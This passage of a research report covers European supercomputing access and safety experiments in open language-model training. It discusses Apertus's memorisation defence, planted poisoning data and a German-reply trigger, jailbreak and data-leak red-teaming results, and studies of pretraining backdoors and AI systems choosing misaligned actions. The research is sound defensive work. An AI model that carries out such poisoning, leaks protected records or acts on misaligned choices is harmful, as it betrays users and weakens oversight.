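A group at ETH Zurich or EPFL can therefore apply to both systems. EuroHPC's main attraction for such a group is probably the middle-sized grant. The group's code will already run on GH200 chips, so it will be easy to move to JUPITER but harder to move to LUMI.

### Where the hours have gone

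EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021, when it opened its first machine to users, and January 2026. The total combines time on ordinary processors and GPUs and isn't broken down by subject, so it doesn't show how much went to language models or AI safety research.

EuroHPC also publishes descriptions of individual projects, including work on drug design, reading old engineering drawings and the uncertainty of weather models. Counting the safety projects would mean searching those descriptions for terms such as "alignment", "robustness", "jailbreak" and "red teaming". This search would still miss safety work inside projects on other subjects, such as the test data planted in Apertus.

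Some awards for language models are on record because EuroHPC gave them as prizes. LUMI reports that four start-ups won the Large AI Grand Challenge in 2024 and shared 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo. The winners were Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge*. An equal split would give each 2 million hours, more than five times the largest grant on the academic AI track.

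Public research groups have also trained open models on these machines, including EuroLLM and Salamandra on MareNostrum 5, and Minerva on Leonardo. The OpenEuroLLM consortium is building another family of models. Safety researchers can attack the released weights, but if they want an experiment done during training, they have to persuade the team to include it before the run starts.

The largest single prize so far is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in February 2026 to select one project to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC gives no figure in hours, but in January it counted 30,324 GPUs in use and 27,104 on the way. If all of them ran for a year, 2.5% would be about 12.6 million GPU hours. If the percentage refers only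 to EuroHPC's own share, the total would be half that or less. The higher estimate is about one and a half times what the Swiss AI Initiative gave out in its whole third call.

Universities could join bids for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge only as partners, because a private company had to lead, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). Applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. They also had to be established and controlled in the EU, which ruled out a Swiss lead. In June the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

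Safety researchers may still gain from it, because the rules require open weights. Anyone with enough computer memory will be able to study the internals of a European model far bigger than Apertus, though loading it will take at least three Alps nodes. The published conditions mention weights and architecture but not checkpoints or training data, which outsiders would need to trace a harmful tendency back to its source. The consortium could still release them, at very little cost compared with the training.

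### The gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a much larger data centre, which a group of companies and public bodies will build and run. The EU will mostly act as a customer. The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted in January, and EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July. It plans up to seven sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides them into two groups, with sizes in "H100-equivalents", meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance:

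| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money per site in all | €500 million | €1 billion |

EuroHPC puts JUPITER at about 24,000 on the same scale, so even a medium site should be roughly JUPITER's size when it opens. The expansion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states have not yet agreed on.

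The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December, and on 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to commit their share of the money. The plan in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories running within 18 months. Safety experiments on them are unlikely before the second half of 2028.

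Most of the computing time will go to paying customers. The EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing hardware, and the participating countries must at least match that. If they only match it, the public purchase is worth at most about a third of the hardware. The consortium sells the remaining capacity, and its customers may include the big global cloud companies.

EuroHPC has also decided in advance which kinds of service to buy. At the medium sites, half of the public time is for platforms where users can train and fine-tune models, and half for ready-made services such as hosted models. At the large sites the split is 60 to 40. The ready-made services are aimed at public administrations and small companies, and are of little use to someone who wants to change how a model is trained. EuroHPC can adjust the split in later contracts.

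Under the regulation, access to the EU's share of computing time is free for bodies governed by public law, which include most public universities. Users may come from any member state or from a country associated to Horizon Europe or certain other EU programmes, so Swiss universities qualify too. EuroHPC's governing board sets the detailed conditions.

### Whether industry comes first

European officials are fairly open about giving priority to industry. EuroHPC's March 2026 slides describe the AI factories' access modes as designed "to prioritise AI innovators – startups, scaleups, SMEs". Other rules also favour companies. Industry has the higher cap on its share of time, companies get answers in days, and their largest AI grant is more than six times the largest academic one. The 2026 regulation directs any time that member states donate to EuroHPC from their own share primarily to start-ups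 and small companies. The gigafactory tender devotes several pages to European sovereignty and describes the sites as "predominantly industrial" and "market-driven". A safety researcher could reasonably conclude that Europe is building these machines to have its own AI industry and that safety research is an afterthought.

But the same rules also give academics substantial access. The cap for science is only five percentage points below the one for industry, and scientists can also apply to the general calls. They need no company partner or prior grant. At the gigafactories, EuroHPC must reserve computing time for EU-funded research and give it priority in scheduling. Its governing board must also monitor how the EU's computing time is divided among types of user and correct any serious imbalance.

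The bias towards industry harms safety research less than it seems to. It matters most for very large training runs, such as the Grand Challenge model, where academics depend on a company for access. The academic track already offers enough time for a controlled experiment with a handful of small models, on easier terms than a ranked competition. But EuroHPC has no route meant for safety research. It reserves no hours for it, runs no dedicated call, and doesn't require the developers of a publicly funded frontier model to let outside researchers study its training. The rule on imbalances won't create such a route, because it compares types of user rather than topics. It also measures their shares against demand, so it doesn't help researchers who never apply.

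## Safety experiments carried out during the training of Apertus

A few safety researchers belonged to the Apertus team, which gave them direct access to the training run. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich was one of the project's advisers, and two contributors, Javi Rando and Michael Aerni, had already worked with Tramèr on data poisoning and on testing privacy defences.

The Apertus team changed the training objective to limit memorisation and added passages from old books to the training data to test whether this worked. These passages came to about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the total. The team also added a small amount of harmless poisoned data and removed text that a classifier had rated as toxic. People who download a finished model can't make such changes to its original training. Nobody would grant the compute for a 70B run just to study memorisation, but these experiments needed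 very little extra compute because the run was going ahead anyway.

### How the Goldfish objective works

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which can breach copyright or expose personal details. Developers can filter a finished model's output or train it to refuse requests for such passages, but the text remains in the weights. Researchers have extracted training data from GPT-3.5 with unusual prompts and from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it on a small dataset. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite these results and therefore intervened during pretraining, using a variant of the "Goldfish loss" that Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024.

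In ordinary pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of that average:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and P is the probability the model gave it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses an omitted token as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict that token at that point. Apertus's training omitted 2% of tokens, or about 0.3 trillion out of 15 trillion.

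The gaps have to fall in the same places every time a passage is repeated. If the procedure picked a new 2% of tokens at random each time, the model would eventually learn the whole passage. The procedure therefore uses a hash, a calculation whose result looks random but is always the same for the same input. For each token, it multiplies the ID numbers of the 50 tokens before it. It then divides the product by the size of a fixed table of random values between 0 and 1, and uses the remainder to pick an entry. If the entry is below 1/50, the token doesn't count.

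A toy version has a window of three tokens, a table with 11 entries and a threshold of 1/4. The text is "The old man rowed home at dusk", and its tokens have the numbers 2, 7, 5, 3, 8, 4 and 9.

| Token to predict | Three tokens before it | Product | Remainder after dividing by 11 | Table entry | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rowed | 2, 7, 5 | 70 | 4 | 0.81 | Yes |
| home | 7, 5, 3 | 105 | 6 | 0.13 | No |
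| at | 5, 3, 8 | 120 | 10 | 0.62 | Yes |
| dusk | 3, 8, 4 | 96 | 8 | 0.47 | Yes |

However often this sentence occurs, training never rewards the model for predicting "home" after "The old man rowed". If the model later starts to reproduce the sentence, it may well still predict "home", because that is an ordinary word there. But if it picks "ashore", it is continuing a sentence that was never in the data, and its output will probably stop matching the original. In Apertus, such a gap occurs about once every 50 tokens.

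### What the planted passages showed

To test the objective, the team used passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, as a stand-in for copyrighted text. It inserted some passages into the training data between 1 and 128 times each and held others back for comparison. After training, it prompted the base models with the opening of a passage, 50 to 5,000 tokens long, and had them generate the next 500 tokens.

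The main measure was Rouge-L. It is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Two unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18, or 90 tokens out of 500, because words like "the" and "of" appear in the same order by chance.

Both models stayed close to that baseline. When the 70B model always chose its most probable next token, it scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those planted 128 times. The longest unbroken copied stretch grew from about 5 tokens to about 6.5. Under this setting the model often fell into loops, which would lower its score even if it had memorised the passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling. The output was then almost as varied as the real books, and the scores still differed little, at 0.175 for unseen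 passages and 0.180 for the most repeated ones.

Of the 10,672 probes, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 were canonical texts, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible, which occur many times elsewhere in the training data.

The model memorized these texts despite the Goldfish objective because copies on the web differ slightly from Gutenberg's. Suppose one website puts a line break between "man" and "rowed" in the toy sentence, and the line break is token number 10. The three tokens before "home" are now 5, 10 and 3, with a product of 150 and a remainder of 7. If entry 7 in the table is 0.90, "home" counts in this copy, and the model learns the word hidden in the other copy.

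The Gutenberg passages have about 21.5 tokens per line, so every window of 50 tokens contains at least two line breaks. A copy with a different layout therefore gets almost entirely different gaps. If the two sets of gaps are independent, each token has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being dropped from both copies, and two copies of a 500-token passage have about an 80% chance of together revealing every token. Differences in how the tokenizer splits words have the same effect.

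This weakness matters little for Shakespeare, but song lyrics and news stories also circulate in many slightly different copies, and the Goldfish objective protects such widely copied texts least.

#### Early and late exposure

The team inserted one set of passages in the first 9 trillion tokens and another between 9 and 12 trillion. Among the best-remembered 5% of passages, the models reproduced those from the earlier set more completely, in some comparisons by 0.1 on Rouge-L, or 50 tokens. This is surprising because the models had less time to forget the later passages.

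But the two sets contain different texts, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that they may differ in complexity. The model may also have seen one set more often than the other. According to the team's token counts, the 70B model consumed 60% of the first data mixture and 41% of the second, which both contained the earlier set, but only 36% of the third, which contained the later set. If the passages were spread evenly, a passage planted 128 times would have appeared in training about 128 times if it was in the earlier set, but only about 46 times if it was in the later one. This difference alone could explain the pattern. A clean test would assign passages to the early and late groups at random and count how often the model saw them.

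### Whether Goldfish was the cause

The Apertus run can't show on its own that the Goldfish objective prevented memorisation, because the team trained no second 70B model without it. The best evidence comes from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who trained smaller Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, once with the ordinary loss and once with Goldfish. Goldfish kept recall low at all three sizes, although recall rose slightly in the 8B model for the most repeated passages. Goldfish did not clearly reduce ability, and the 8B Goldfish model did slightly better on nearly every benchmark than the 8B model trained with the ordinary loss. By the usual formula for training compute, all six runs would take about 11,000 GPU hours at Apertus's efficiency, a third of a small grant on Alps.

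These pairs are good evidence for small models and short runs, but the planted passages were spread much more thinly in the main run. In 83 billion tokens, a passage planted 128 times appears about once every 650 million tokens. In the first 9 trillion tokens of the Apertus run, it appeared about once every 70 billion, and another 6 trillion tokens followed. The 70B model might have forgotten such passages under the ordinary loss too. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that a science of AI must study how models change during training, summarises evidence that models need substantial repetition to memorise text verbatim. It adds that at scale most sequences leave no detectable trace.

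The 22 famous texts show that Apertus could memorise text, but they don't settle the question because the web contains far more than 128 copies of the Bible. Training a matching 70B model for comparison would settle it, but would take another 6 million GPU hours.

Outsiders could run a test that needs less compute. Swiss AI's *Apertus*, the download page for the first 70B model, offers intermediate checkpoints and scripts for rebuilding the training data. A group could take an 8B checkpoint, insert new passages into 100 billion tokens of text, and continue training with and without the Goldfish loss. The two runs would take about 8,700 GPU hours. They would miss any effect that depends on 70B parameters, but they would introduce the passages to a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

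### The poison nobody seems to have tested

The team also planted synthetic data to study poisoning, with two harmless targets. The first was a set of false facts about Pokémon, each supported by 50 documents. These included imitation fan websites, conversations with an assistant, and dense paragraphs that repeated the claim in different words. The correct facts appear elsewhere in the data, so the poisoning had to override them to succeed.

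The second target was a trigger, a nonsense string meant to switch the finished model's replies to German. The poison consisted of 50 short conversations, each planted twice in the training data, in which a user asks a question in English followed by the string and the assistant replies in German.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose these targets because they do little damage and are easy to overwrite. They added the poisoned data only in the early stages of pretraining, up to about 8.8 trillion tokens for the 70B model and 7 trillion for the 8B. The models then trained on at least 6 trillion more tokens and went through post-training, neither of which was meant to reinforce the planted behaviour. The experiment tested whether the behaviour would survive this further training. If a hundred examples among 15 trillion tokens can leave a lasting trigger, an attacker wouldn't need to control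 much of the web.

The first Apertus report gives no results for the poison, and nobody appears to have published any in the 15 months since. The same dataset contains other probes that also seem to be unused. Some are random token sequences with varied openings, designed to evade the Goldfish hash. Others describe 100 invented events, with 15 documents for each event. The team withheld some of these documents and repeated others 10, 100 or 1,000 times to test whether the model learns the content of a text even when it can't reproduce the wording.

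Other teams have deliberately poisoned pretraining data and reported the results. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models trained with two kinds of harmless poison, with each poisoned sample appearing once. All three models learned to respond to the triggers, the larger ones more reliably. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines at least seven experiments in a single run, much as Apertus did. One of them poisons 0.1% of the data to make the model leak its prompt and 0.01% to make it produce garbage.

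The trigger conversations made up a far smaller share of the training data in Apertus, about a billionth if each had about 200 tokens. The number of examples is less unusual, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used between 100 and 500 in separately trained models. Apertus could add a test of whether the effect of so few examples lasts through a full-length training run and realistic post-training.

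That test should take a few GPU hours at most. Anyone with a server that can hold the 70B model could ask it a thousand English questions, with the trigger, with a different nonsense string and with nothing added, and count the German replies. Repeating the test on the checkpoints would show when the behaviour appeared and whether it faded. Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the first version and so extends the experiment. A null result would also be worth publishing, although one trigger failing in one run would be weak evidence about other triggers.

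### Filtering before training, values after it

Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on post-training to stop an open model from revealing dangerous information, because users can undo that training. They therefore applied several filters to the data before pretraining, including one for toxic text in nine languages. For this filter, they trained a small classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores.

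The filter is a poor match for that argument. The classifiers learned mainly from examples of racism, sexism, religious hatred, contempt for disabled people, and violence and abuse. A calm, well-written guide to making a nerve agent might pass all of them. The team also didn't apply the filter to code, mathematics or the educational web collections, which it regarded as already selective. One of those collections made up more than half of the first data mixture. No Apertus model was trained on unfiltered data, so the size of the filter's effect on the model's behaviour is unknown.

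The Swiss AI Charter, the team's statement of values for the model, has 11 articles on matters such as harm, privacy, neutrality in disputes and sustainability. Article 10, the most directly relevant to AI safety, requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the system show no self-preservation or power-seeking.

The team applied the Charter during post-training. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, to pick out about 73,000 prompts on ideologically contested topics. Several models answered each prompt, and Qwen3-32B rated the answers from 1 to 9 using the full Charter. Training used each answer's rank rather than its raw rating. For example, an answer rated at least as high as eight of Apertus's own ten attempts earned a reward of 0.8. An existing model trained on human preferences rated the answers to about 380,000 less contested prompts.

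In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article of the Charter. People readily agree with principles like clear answers and preventing harm, though, and the respondents did not judge the model's behaviour. In practice, Apertus was trained to follow the Charter using Qwen3-32B's ratings of how well answers complied with it. The team checked these ratings on answers it had deliberately made progressively worse, but Qwen3-32B had also produced those answers.

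For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues added a final stage of Charter training to the 8B model and published the checkpoints from before and after it. This makes the Charter's effect easier to study, because researchers can compare the two checkpoints without training a model themselves. The 70B model did not go through this stage.

### Safety scores and jailbreaks

HarmBench is a standard set of requests for harmful help, on topics from chemical weapons to harassment. The score is the percentage of attempts that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first Apertus models and many others:

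| Model | Overall | Direct requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B (fully open) | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Apertus 70B does better overall than Llama 3.3 70B but far worse than Qwen2.5 72B. The gap with Qwen comes entirely from jailbreaks, since Apertus refuses direct requests slightly more often than Qwen does.

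The Apertus team deliberately did not pursue jailbreak resistance, because anyone with the weights can remove it by fine-tuning. The team left this protection to the filters that operators put around a model. It also worried that too much emphasis on safety would make the model less useful.

The argument is sound for someone who has downloaded the weights, but most people who use Apertus through a service can't fine-tune it. CSCS reports, for instance, that the canton of Ticino runs a translation service on Apertus. In such services, the model's own resistance to jailbreaks helps prevent misuse if the operator's filter fails or there is no filter. Qwen2.5 72B, also an open-weight model, resists the same jailbreaks much better, so releasing the weights doesn't rule out stronger resistance.

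Apertus is a poor test of new jailbreaks because its developers chose not to defend against them. A jailbreak that works on Apertus may fail on a model whose developers tried to prevent jailbreaks. Apertus is more useful as a starting point for testing defences, since its resistance to jailbreaks has plenty of room for improvement.

The team also ran LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages. Apertus 70B did about equally badly in all of them. For requests about crime, the severity-weighted scores ranged from 38% in Vietnamese to 44% in Korean, with English at 39% (lower is better). Models whose safety training was mostly in English often comply with harmful requests in less common languages, but there is little sign of that in these results. However, the test covers only 12 of the 1,811 languages in the pretraining data.

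### An outside test of version 1.5

In November 2026, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland published a safety study of Apertus 1.5, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*. It tests whether an organisation can protect personal data just by instructing the model to keep it confidential. Each test gave the model three invented personal records, as a hospital or tax office might, and told it to disclose data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then asked about someone else.

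When the user directly asked for another person's social security number and diagnosis, Apertus 70B leaked data in 4% of cases and the 8B model in 26%. When the user gave a wrong value and asked for a correction, the rates rose to 95% and 96%. An explicit rule against correcting such details lowered them only to 88% and 93%. Llama 3.3 70B leaked data in 10% of cases when asked for a correction, and Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, never did. The weakness therefore affects Apertus and some other models, but not all open models.

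Apertus 1.5 can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In the 8B model, turning this on raised the share of cases in which protected data appeared in the reasoning or the answer from 69% to 87%. The tests used invented records and no outside safeguards, so the rates describe the model alone, not a service with safeguards around it.

Otroshi Shahreza also tested the published checkpoints from each stage of post-training and found that post-training did not consistently improve safety. Most open-weight releases include only the final model, which makes this comparison impossible. The rest of the study needed only downloaded weights.

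A side result of the study concerns *Kinder der Landstrasse*, a programme under which a Swiss foundation took about 600 Yenish children from their families between 1926 and 1973. When asked what happened to Yenish children, Apertus 8B mostly described the forced removals. When asked about the programme by its official name, which presents it as relief work, most of the models described a children's charity. This result would be a good one to investigate with Apertus, because a researcher could search its pretraining data for the official name and read the documents that contain it.

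### One run at each size

The team trained each size of Apertus once, so there is no way to tell how much of any result is due to chance. Comparing the two sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The 8B model skipped the second data mixture and stopped receiving poison earlier. It probably also saw fewer copies of the early planted passages than the 70B model, and more copies of the late ones. The 70B model trained at a learning rate that the team now thinks was too low, and Xu and colleagues doubled it for version 1.5. If the trigger turned out to work in only one size, the number of parameters would be one of several possible reasons.

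The Goldfish objective also makes Apertus unusual. An attack that fails to extract its training data might succeed on a model of the same size trained with a standard loss.

Apertus is also less capable than the leading models. The first Apertus 70B scored 30.6% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing gives 25%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 59.6%. Version 1.5 improves on nearly every benchmark. It handles much longer texts and uses tools more effectively, and reasoning adds up to 20 points in mathematics for the 8B model. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and frontier models are further ahead still.

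Some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most require a capable model, such as recognising a test, hiding a plan from a monitor, or sabotaging a long task without getting caught. If Apertus does none of these things, it may be unable to. Reasoning is also hard to study in the 70B model. Otroshi Shahreza found that it rarely reasons when a user turns the feature on, and had to insert the opening reasoning marker by hand.

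The usual reply is that data and checkpoints matter more than capability for some questions. *Position* uses memorisation as its main example, because researchers with access to training have been able to predict what a model will memorise and then test the prediction. Data and checkpoints also matter more for studying how many poisoned examples a trigger needs, when the trigger appears and whether later training removes it. API access to a frontier model doesn't help with these questions, however capable the model is.

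The reply works for questions about how a model learns something in training, but not for questions about what a much more capable model would do with what it learned. Some questions involve both. In the study by Minder and colleagues, for example, the timing of the comments on values mattered much more in the larger models, which also had more training data. An effect missing in Apertus could still appear in a stronger model.

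The next Apertus run could avoid some of the weaknesses of the first one. Xu and colleagues gave the 70B model only half of its planned extra training, to free resources for the next pretraining project. In version 1.5 they settled the list of datasets before each stage began, because changing it later would have made the run skip or repeat documents. If the next run works the same way, researchers who want to randomise the planted passages, record the exact exposures or include a stronger poison will need the team's agreement before the first stage starts.

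## Experiments that train several models to compare them

The Apertus team trained each size of its model once, so nobody can say how much of the models' low memorisation was due to the Goldfish objective. Researchers answer this kind of question with a controlled pretraining study, in which they train two or more models that differ in one respect, such as whether the training text includes a particular set of documents. The models have the same architecture, are trained on the same number of tokens and go through the same post-training. If they behave differently, the documents are the likely cause.

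Each extra model adds to the bill. For V variants, each trained with S random seeds, the usual rule becomes:

C ≈ V × S × 6 × N × T

Training four variants with three seeds each takes as much compute as twelve ordinary runs. Most teams save compute by using fewer seeds, and only one of the six studies below reports repeating its pretraining with different seeds.

Changing only one thing between models is also hard. A team that filters out 8% of its documents has to replace them, usually by repeating some of the remaining ones, or the filtered model will train on fewer tokens. If a team starts an intervention later in training, the model also gets less of it. These side effects are probably small, but they matter when the result is a difference of a few percentage points.

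Poisoning studies require training fewer models. If the planted behaviour should appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, researchers can compare one model's responses with and without the trigger. This is why a single Apertus run could include a poisoning experiment.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the model. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and varied how strictly they removed documents on biology with possible military uses. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, dropping every one that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A milder version sent those documents to a small classifier, which let many of them back in.

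The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, which is no better than guessing. The average score on general benchmarks barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

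The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. That is a large improvement, although the whole attack took only about 34 GPU hours, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than compute, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

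A more basic limit of filtering is that when the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one did. A model that can search the web may therefore not need the knowledge in its weights. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous topics, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

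### Rewriting harmful text

Other teams have used pretraining to change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that deleting harmful web pages throws away useful information, so they rewrote many of them. A page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. An 8B Llama model produced most of this text, which totals about 100 billion tokens. The team also added conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and articles that teach moral lessons. They inserted a special tag into harmful passages as well. A model that has learned the tag can avoid harmful text by dropping any continuation after which it predicts the tag.

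The result was a 1.7B model called SafeLM. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. SafeLM did no worse on standard benchmarks, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

Five of the same researchers then asked when the rewritten text should enter training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the interventions at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the interventions began, the models saw only safe text. Under ordinary text generation, the models that got the interventions after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe before post-training. When the team used the tag to steer the output, introducing the interventions at the start worked best,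 presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant.

The models that started on the rewritten text earlier also saw more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, so timing must matter too. That is reasonable, but they appear to have trained each variant once, and chance differences between training runs could also produce an uneven pattern. Their error ranges for ordinary generation don't capture those differences, because they come from sampling each model's answers five times.

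The poor result for safe-only text seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Knowledge of virology is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily reproduce it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

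If this is right, the Apertus filter is less likely to have worked well. It targeted toxic text, and of the kinds of filtering tested in controlled experiments, that kind has worked least well.

### Changing what the text says about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including film plots in which machines turn on people and research papers on how they might. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way by comparing four 6.9B models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice, making the bad choice in one model's documents and the good choice in the other's.

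The test put each model in a scenario and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training data | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
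| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is more convincing because the team wrote no documents for its questions. It wrote thousands for each question in the middle column, so the 9% there could mean little more than that the model had learned the answers. But the right-hand questions have the same format as the middle ones and cover similar dilemmas, and they only ask a model to choose between two written options. A 6.9B model can't carry out the long tasks in which deception or sabotage would be a real danger.

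Removing text about AI also helped, which is some evidence against the idea that filtering works only for knowledge. Adding good examples helped much more, and the advantage remained after post-training. When instructed by a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

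Two results fit the theory less well. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary data. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data begins to misbehave more widely.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model that was given the good examples only in the last 1 billion tokens of its training. After post-training, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that had them throughout. By the compute formula, those last billion tokens take about 38 GPU hours on Alps, while the full run takes about 20,700. A laboratory with a downloaded checkpoint and a single server could get most of the benefit, although finding this out required a comparison that included full training runs.

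Studies so far disagree on when to add material during pretraining. Minder and colleagues at EPFL found that comments on values had a much larger effect on how models handled moral dilemmas when they were included throughout pretraining than when they were added late. Sam and colleagues found that it was often best to start in the middle. Tice and colleagues found that adding material only at the very end worked nearly as well as including it throughout. The three teams added different material and measured different behaviour, and none had enough compute to repeat its runs, so it is too early to give developers a general rule.

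### Poisoning from scratch

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a secret trigger. Researchers had planted backdoors during fine-tuning for years before anyone tested whether an attacker could plant one in pretraining text and have it survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did so with models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data with one of four aims:

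| Aim of the poison | Did the effect survive post-training? |
|---|---|
| Produce gibberish when the trigger appears | Yes, in up to 100% of answers |
| Reveal the contents of a private prompt | Yes, and more strongly in larger models |
| Favour one product, or one false fact, over another (no trigger needed) | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No |

The result in the last row is the most reassuring, but it may not hold for more capable models. The poisoning clearly had an effect, because the poisoned models often produced nonsense when given the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of data, weren't capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

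They also tried the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. But nobody knew whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, a fixed share would require far more poisoned documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* shows that, for one simple attack, larger models do not need more poisoned documents. The team trained 72 models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination with three seeds. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish on command, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up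 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13B model and about 20 times that share for the smallest model.

The two studies' results are closer in token counts than in their headline percentages. In the first, the gibberish attack worked with about 1 million poisoned tokens and was not clearly effective with 100,000. In the second, it worked with about 420,000 and failed with about 170,000. The trigger conversations in Apertus came to perhaps 20,000 tokens. They were meant to teach the model to switch to German, which may be easier or harder to teach than gibberish, but it would not be surprising if the trigger did not work.

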